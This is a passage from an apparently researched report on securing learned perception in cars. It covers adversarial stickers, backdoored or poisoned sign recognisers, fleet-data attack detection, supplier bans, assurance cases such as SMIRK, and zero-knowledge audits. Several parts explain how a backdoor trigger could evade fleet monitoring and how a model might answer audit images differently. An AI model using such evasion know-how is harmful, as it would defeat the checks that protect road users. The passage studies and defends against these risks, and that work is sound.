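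Even a legitimate update can invalidate earlier tests if it includes a retrained network. Suppose the old and new versions each misclassify 100 of 10,000 test signs, but only 40 of those signs are the same. Accuracy is still 99%, yet the new model misclassifies 60 signs that the old one classified correctly, and one of them might be a stop sign. The carmaker therefore needs to compare individual results as well as averages, and repeat its adversarial tests, before it decides under UN Regulation 156 whether the update affects the approval. It also needs to check the thresholds of the runtime monitors, which engineers may have set to suit the old model's outputs.

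As a precaution, manufacturers can run the new model in some cars without letting it control them, and compare its outputs with the old model's. This can reveal ordinary regressions in real traffic, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger appears.

Fleets that learn from their own recordings need extra care, because anyone who can stage a scene in front of the cars can add to the training data. Requiring examples from many places and dates before retraining would make such an attack harder, though a patient attacker could still supply them.

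Researchers who find a weakness usually tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to respond before they publish. For conventional software, 90 days is a common limit. A weakness to sticker attacks may take longer to fix, because the carmaker has to retrain and retest the model. The same model may also be in other brands' cars, so the supplier has to warn all its customers.

### Recognising an attack in fleet data

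A single missed stop sign looks like an ordinary mistake, so a manufacturer has a better chance of recognising an attack if it compares many cars at the same place. Suppose a recogniser normally misses one stop sign in 1,000 approaches, and 200 connected cars pass a certain junction each day. On average, the cars would miss the sign there 0.2 times a day. If misses were independent, five or more would occur by chance on about one day in 440,000. If five misses in a day triggered an alert, a manufacturer monitoring 100,000 such signs would get a false alert about every four days, which a small team could investigate.

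In practice, most alerts would have innocent causes, such as snow or a branch in front of the sign, so someone has to look at the images. Comparing software versions also helps, because a branch should affect all of them, whereas an adversarial sticker may fool only one. If a problem begins the day after an update, the update is a likely cause.

This method depends on the car recording that it missed something. The car could detect a sign it missed if its map shows one or if the driver brakes. A backdoor that hides a pedestrian from the car is harder to find, because the log of detected objects would show an empty road. Investigators would need the original camera images. An attacker who used a trigger only once, against one car, would leave no pattern across the fleet.

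*China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that new cars in China with smart driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. This could help manufacturers find attacks, but it also creates more data to steal and another remote connection to protect.

No confirmed case of an attacker poisoning or backdooring a model in a production car appears to be public. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears and manufacturers publish little fleet data. All the success rates above come from researchers who poisoned their own models.

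### Excluding suppliers by country

Because tests can't rule out a hidden backdoor, the United States has restricted who may supply certain vehicle hardware and software. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finalised its connected-vehicle rule in January 2025. For vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), the rule covers hardware and software that connect the vehicle to the outside world, and software for automated driving systems. The part on automated driving appears not to cover software that only assists a driver.

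| Ban | Start |
|---|---|
| Covered software from companies tied to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sale of connected cars by manufacturers tied to those countries, even if they build the cars in the US | Model year 2027 |
| Import of connectivity hardware from companies tied to those countries | Model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

The rule covers an item if a company with sufficient ties to China or Russia designed, developed, manufactured or supplied it, according to BIS. Importers and manufacturers must declare each year that they comply. To do this truthfully, a carmaker has to trace its suppliers, so the rule also encourages better component records. BIS can authorise exceptions, and it has issued three general ones, according to *Import ban on connected vehicles narrowed with general authorizations*.

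The software ban now affects cars going on sale. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that the car's software is developed in the United States but installed in China. Ford was likely to begin importing the 2027 model in January.

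Congress may go further. On 3 December 2026, lawmakers from both parties and both chambers announced a deal on the Connected Vehicle Security Act. The draft would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, in phases from January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). Neither chamber had passed it by 4 December (IANS, 2026, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*). An earlier version included ownership thresholds that could have affected carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). In July, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned that the bill needed substantial changes (Li, 2026, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*).

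The main objection is that origin is a poor measure of security. The Nautilus needs a licence because of where Ford installs software written in America, but an American company could train a model on a poisoned public dataset and still comply fully with the rule. The rule doesn't require anyone to test the model by attacking it, inspect its training data or measure its adversarial accuracy. The motives are also mixed. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the bill's sponsors describe Chinese cars as a national security threat because of the data they collect, but they also want to protect American jobs from subsidised competition.

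The case for judging suppliers by their country of origin is strongest for software updates. A supplier may be able to change a car's software for many years after the sale, and a government could order a company under its control to misuse that access. Testing the current model cannot rule out later misuse, but banning the supplier removes its access. Approved suppliers could still have a dishonest employee or a hacked server, so carmakers need to apply the same checks to them even with a ban in place.

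## Can the evidence support a measurable claim of security?

Even after a carmaker has trained its sign recogniser on attacks, added a second sensor and checked its suppliers, it has to persuade an approval authority that the car is secure enough. It can set out its reasons in an assurance case. Published examples show that engineers can build a detailed case for a learned component, but the numbers in these examples apply to ordinary driving, and regulators and engineers have not agreed on equivalent numbers for attacks.

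### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a broad claim, such as "a sticker will not make the car miss a stop sign". Engineers divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for a test, an analysis or a record to support it. They also argue why the narrower claims, if true, make the broad one true. A case can therefore fail even when all its evidence is accurate. For example, a recogniser may have read 98% of stickered signs correctly, but that result gives the claim little support if the testers used only stickers designed to fool a different model.

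Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method adds "defeaters", which are recorded reasons why a claim or argument might be wrong. Engineers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the sticker claim, one defeater might be that the testers did not know the car remembers signs. Recording these doubts helps because people who build a case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

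UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires developers to produce a safety case and have an independent assessor check it. It lists many topics the case must address but does not set a level of risk that a vehicle must meet. On security, it mainly requires the developer to have a plan.

### Six stages for a learned component

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explain how to build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Their method has six stages, each of which ends with a written argument:

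1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the component must do to keep the whole vehicle safe. For example, it might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into measurable requirements for the model, such as detecting people with at least 93% accuracy. Some requirements must cover robustness, which here means coping with inputs somewhat different from the training data.
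3. **Data.** They collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and divide them into separate sets for development, the developers' own tests and independent verification.
4. **Learning.** They train several candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for their decisions.
5. **Verification.** People outside the development team test the model on data its developers have not seen, or try to prove that it has a required property.
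6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the full system, test it under the intended conditions and record its errors.

Under AMLAS, a security requirement belongs in the safety case only if it affects the safety of the model's output. A sticker that hides a stop sign clearly affects that safety, so a team could write a requirement against it. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a mathematical proof can be correct but uninformative. A proof that one image keeps its label when pixel values change by less than 0.06 reveals little about how the network will perform in rain.

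AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk. The vehicle's safety engineers have to supply one, perhaps from an existing system, a standard or expert opinion. The 93% figure is only an example, but a published safety case already uses it.

### The emergency brake gets a safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, the emergency-brake prototype that researchers had also assessed with the ALTAI checklist. They published the code, the data and the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS requires. The safety case covers a simulated car on an empty country road, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian.

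Testers from the company Infotiv, who had not helped develop the network, checked it on 208,884 simulated images, with and without the "safety cage" that rejects unfamiliar-looking objects.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
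| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network needed the safety cage to meet the limit on false detections, but the cage also rejected real pedestrians. Within 80 metres, misses rose from 210 to 2,972. More than 90% of the extra misses involved one figure, a construction worker. The three figures in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the cage apparently treated the worker as an anomaly.

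The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the test report allows 3%. With its safety cage, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the test report's limit but not the specification's. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because the team published so much of its evidence, which is a good argument for open safety cases.

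The 93% limit also has a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took it from the example in AMLAS and checked that it worked in SMIRK's simulated tests, but did not derive it from an acceptable rate of deaths or injuries.

The team then tested the full system in 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, selected from 2,430 combinations of conditions. SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two crashes, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, so braking had almost no effect. Both crashes still counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking. Even if the 25 encounters had been a random sample, braking in all of them would rule out only failure rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence.

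Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated scenes had little variety, that the radar model was simple and that the safety cage was unreliable within 10 metres, where they switched it off. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who contributed what. This makes it harder for outsiders to hold anyone accountable for an error.

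The safety case excludes deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 does, so it does not examine how an attacker might exploit the safety cage. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. This rule helps prevent false braking, but an attacker could stop the car from braking for a pedestrian by making the pedestrian look strange in a single image.

### A case in 150 parts

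A case for a complete self-driving system is much larger. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a system from the British company Wayve in which one neural network performs the whole driving task. The framework divides development into three phases and fifteen steps. For each step, engineers make claims about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and further claims about how well each has been checked. This produces at least 150 smaller cases.

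Such a structure makes it harder to overlook a topic, but it does not strengthen the evidence. The evidence that suitable people are testing the system is their CVs and reports confirming their qualifications. The evidence for threat analysis after the car goes on sale is a documented method and an audit report. The published tables contain no results from attacks on the driving network. They also have no column for defeaters, although recording such doubts is a main purpose of Assurance 2.0.

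Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are "insufficient to support the argument of complex evidence" and plan to develop quantitative ones. Until then, an authority could find all 150 parts satisfactory and still not know how often a sticker makes the car fail to recognize a stop sign.

### Where a risk target comes from

BMW has published a more quantitative approach, which it used for its first level 3 system. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) start with a target for the whole vehicle:

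*k × injury rate with the system < injury rate with human drivers*

The safety margin *k* is greater than 1, and the rule applies separately at each level of injury severity. In an invented example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, so the system's rate must stay below (1.5 × 10⁻⁷)/*k* per hour.

Engineers then work out how well each part of the car must perform. Suppose a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated miss rates *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₃* are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

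*p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵*

If engineers tested only the complete car, they would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and an attacker can target two at once.

Werling and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in cars, for leaving out this derivation. The specification assumes that engineers have already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the vehicle's risk target into error limits for the AI component. For level 3 and above, however, ISO 26262 has no adequate way to handle a perception system that will always make some errors, and ISO 21448 recommends dividing up the target without clearly explaining how. A team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 carefully could therefore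 easily end up with an error limit that has no connection with acceptable risk, as SMIRK's 93% illustrates.

BMW's framework addresses this problem for faults, performance limits and incomplete specifications, but not specifically for attacks. Its injury rates exclude crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent, so it is unclear whether a crash caused by an attacker's sticker would count.

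Ullrich and colleagues suggest relying more on data throughout a system's life. Engineers would monitor whether real driving still matches the assumptions behind the training and test data. If the two diverged, they would change the model or restrict where the car may drive itself. Such monitoring could work well for an unfamiliar road layout, but less well against a careful attacker.

### What 275 million miles can show

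The most direct way to measure safety is to drive and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driving this would take. If *F* is the chance of a fatality in any given mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *(1 − F)ⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than a chosen limit, *n* must be large enough that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing those miles without a fatality:

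*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)*

In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet's death rate is no higher than this, a test would have to cover about 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one fatality occurred during the test, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

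Estimating the actual rate takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe about 96 fatalities over 8.8 billion miles to measure a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles to within 20%. Robotaxi fleets now have far more than 100 cars, so 275 million miles is no longer unrealistic. However, the result applies only to the software that drove those miles, and manufacturers keep changing it.

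*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models requiring billions of miles use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not apply to the 275 million mile figure, which is calculated with the binomial distribution. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion mile figure, because that calculation assumes enough fatalities for the Gaussian approximation to work well.

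*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a more fundamental objection. Developers have reasons for confidence before the first test drive, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to that confidence. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the car's fatality rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles, and a 10% chance that it is 5. After 50 million miles without a fatality, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 1%. Prior knowledge greatly reduces the mileage needed, but the result depends on how reliable the initial 90% estimate was.

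### Why mileage does not measure security

These calculations assume that future driving will resemble the test miles. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a possible new cause of crashes, but a fleet's past mileage cannot show how often such attacks will occur.

Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a fatality before anyone has designed a sticker that keeps its cars from detecting stop signs. Someone then publishes a design that works on 90% of approaches, and people put it on 50 signs. If 200 of the fleet's cars pass each sign every day, they will miss stop signs 9,000 times a day. The fleet's safety record is still accurate, but no one could have predicted these failures from it.

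It helps to separate the risk into parts:

*harmful events per year = encounters with an attack × success rate × share that other safeguards fail to contain*

Nobody can reliably predict the number of encounters, but testers can measure the other two factors for a particular attack. A measurable security claim should therefore be conditional, such as "if a car encounters this sticker, it will miss the sign on no more than 1% of approaches."

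Supporting that claim takes much less driving than measuring a fatality rate. By the same formula, 299 approaches without a miss would show it with 95% confidence, which would take about 100 hours at the pace of the rooftop tests on production cars. But the result would apply only to one sticker under the tested conditions.

### A case for traffic-sign recognition

A manufacturer would need at least the following claims to show that "traffic-sign recognition is acceptably secure." The last column shows what is missing from the argument.

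| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining risk is acceptable | A comparison with human drivers | An agreed limit on harm from attacks |
| The case covers the relevant attackers | TARA and a review of published attacks | Agreed sticker sizes, budgets and levels of access |
| Testers searched hard enough | Adaptive attacks by an independent team | A rule for when they may stop |
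| The recogniser resists the attacks they found | Success rate per approach | A pass mark |
| It also resists untested attacks | Patch certificates | Certificates for larger stickers, complete scenes and false signs |
| Other safeguards contain a misread sign | Track tests and simulations under attack | An agreed limit on joint failures |
| The model has no backdoor | Data records, signatures and scans | A credible estimate of the chance of a hidden trigger |
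| The manufacturer will find and repair new weaknesses | Fleet monitoring and update records | A maximum response time |

Some of the gaps need research. For instance, nobody yet knows how to estimate the chance of a hidden trigger. Others need a decision that more testing can inform but not settle, such as how many missed signs are acceptable or how quickly a manufacturer must respond.

A manufacturer could make a narrower claim today. It might give an outside team full access to the model and one month to design stickers that cover less than a tenth of a stop sign. It could then report that the most effective sticker made the car fail to stop on no more than 1% of daylight approaches at 30 to 50 km/h. Each number is open to debate, but an authority could check the claim and compare it with another manufacturer's.

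### Candidate measures

Attacker cost is a natural measure of security, because many people will give up if an attack costs more than they can gain. It should include expertise and equipment as well as money. An adversarial sticker might take €20,000 of work to design, but anyone who obtains the file may be able to print a copy for a few euros. A manufacturer should therefore report both the design cost and the copying cost, with a date, since better AI tools may reduce the design cost.

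Time to break is the time a team needs to find a working attack. It is easy to understand and can show whether a new version is harder to attack, provided the teams have similar skills and access. But as the tests of intrusion detectors showed, the time a slow method takes may reveal little about how long a better one would take. If one team fails to find an attack within 20 days, another attacker could still find one sooner.

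Red teams try to defeat the complete car, so they can find weaknesses that a test of the recogniser alone would miss. A single success can disprove a claim that no such attack exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence for that claim. If ten independent teams all fail, the success rate among similar teams could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and a more skilled team might do better.

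Certified coverage is the share of test cases that a proof protects. It is the only one of these measures that covers attacks nobody has tried, but so far the proofs mainly apply to small patches on cropped images.

Attacker cost and time to break measure the effort an attack takes, while red-team results and certified coverage measure how the system responds. A regulator could sensibly ask for the red team's success rate at a stated budget, and for certified coverage where available. It should not combine the four measures into a single score, because a high cost for the first attacker would hide a high success rate for everyone who copies the attack.

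### Rigorous process or measured result?

Some engineers doubt that security needs a numerical target, and software safety provides a precedent. Werling and colleagues note that no statistical method for validating software reliability is broadly accepted. Developers therefore rely on processes that past projects have shown to work, and use stricter ones where a failure would be more dangerous. The proposed cybersecurity assurance levels take the same approach. Regulators' reasons for preferring process requirements, such as the speed at which new attacks appear, also support this view.

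The opposing view is that a security claim is empty if no result could contradict it. Qualified staff can complete every document, pass every audit and still produce a recogniser that a sticker fools on 90% of approaches. There is also less evidence that following a process works here than in conventional software, where decades of failures have taught engineers which programming practices work. Almost no road attacks on learned recognisers have been confirmed, so engineers have little to learn from about which practices make them secure.

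Both views are partly right. Only a measured result can show how the recogniser responds to a particular attack, but readers must judge whether the testers searched hard enough for attacks largely from the process they followed. Any result should lapse when the manufacturer retrains the model or someone publishes a better attack.

### Audits that keep the model secret

An outside auditor can make both kinds of evidence more credible, but manufacturers may be reluctant to hand over their models. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) propose audits based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data it used. They cite Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently during tests, as an example of why auditors need such proof.

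For a sign recogniser, the manufacturer could register a cryptographic fingerprint of its model. The auditor would supply test images, and the manufacturer would return the labels with proof that the registered model had produced them. Mathematically, it proves that it knows a secret *w* for which:

*C(x, w) = y*

Here *x* is the image, *w* the model's secret parameters, *y* the label and *C* the network's calculation. Software rewrites this calculation as additions and multiplications, and uses lookup tables for steps that cannot be written that way. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing *w*.

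This would stop a manufacturer from submitting answers from a different, more robust model. It would not show that the test images were well chosen, or that the cars on sale use the registered model, so the auditor would have to check the cars' software separately. The model might also recognise the test images and respond to them differently.

Secrecy makes attack testing harder too. A white-box attack needs the model's gradients, which the proof is designed to hide, so the manufacturer would have to run the attack itself and prove that it did so correctly. The manufacturer would also see the auditor's test images and could train later models on them.

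Scaramuzza and colleagues demonstrated their method on financial risk auditing, and their performance tests included a small image-recognition network. They consider full zero-knowledge proofs most suitable for occasional audits. For continuous checks, secure hardware or proofs for a random sample of results would require less computation. If a carmaker trusts an independent laboratory, giving it confidential access to the model is simpler and lets it test the model with stronger attacks.
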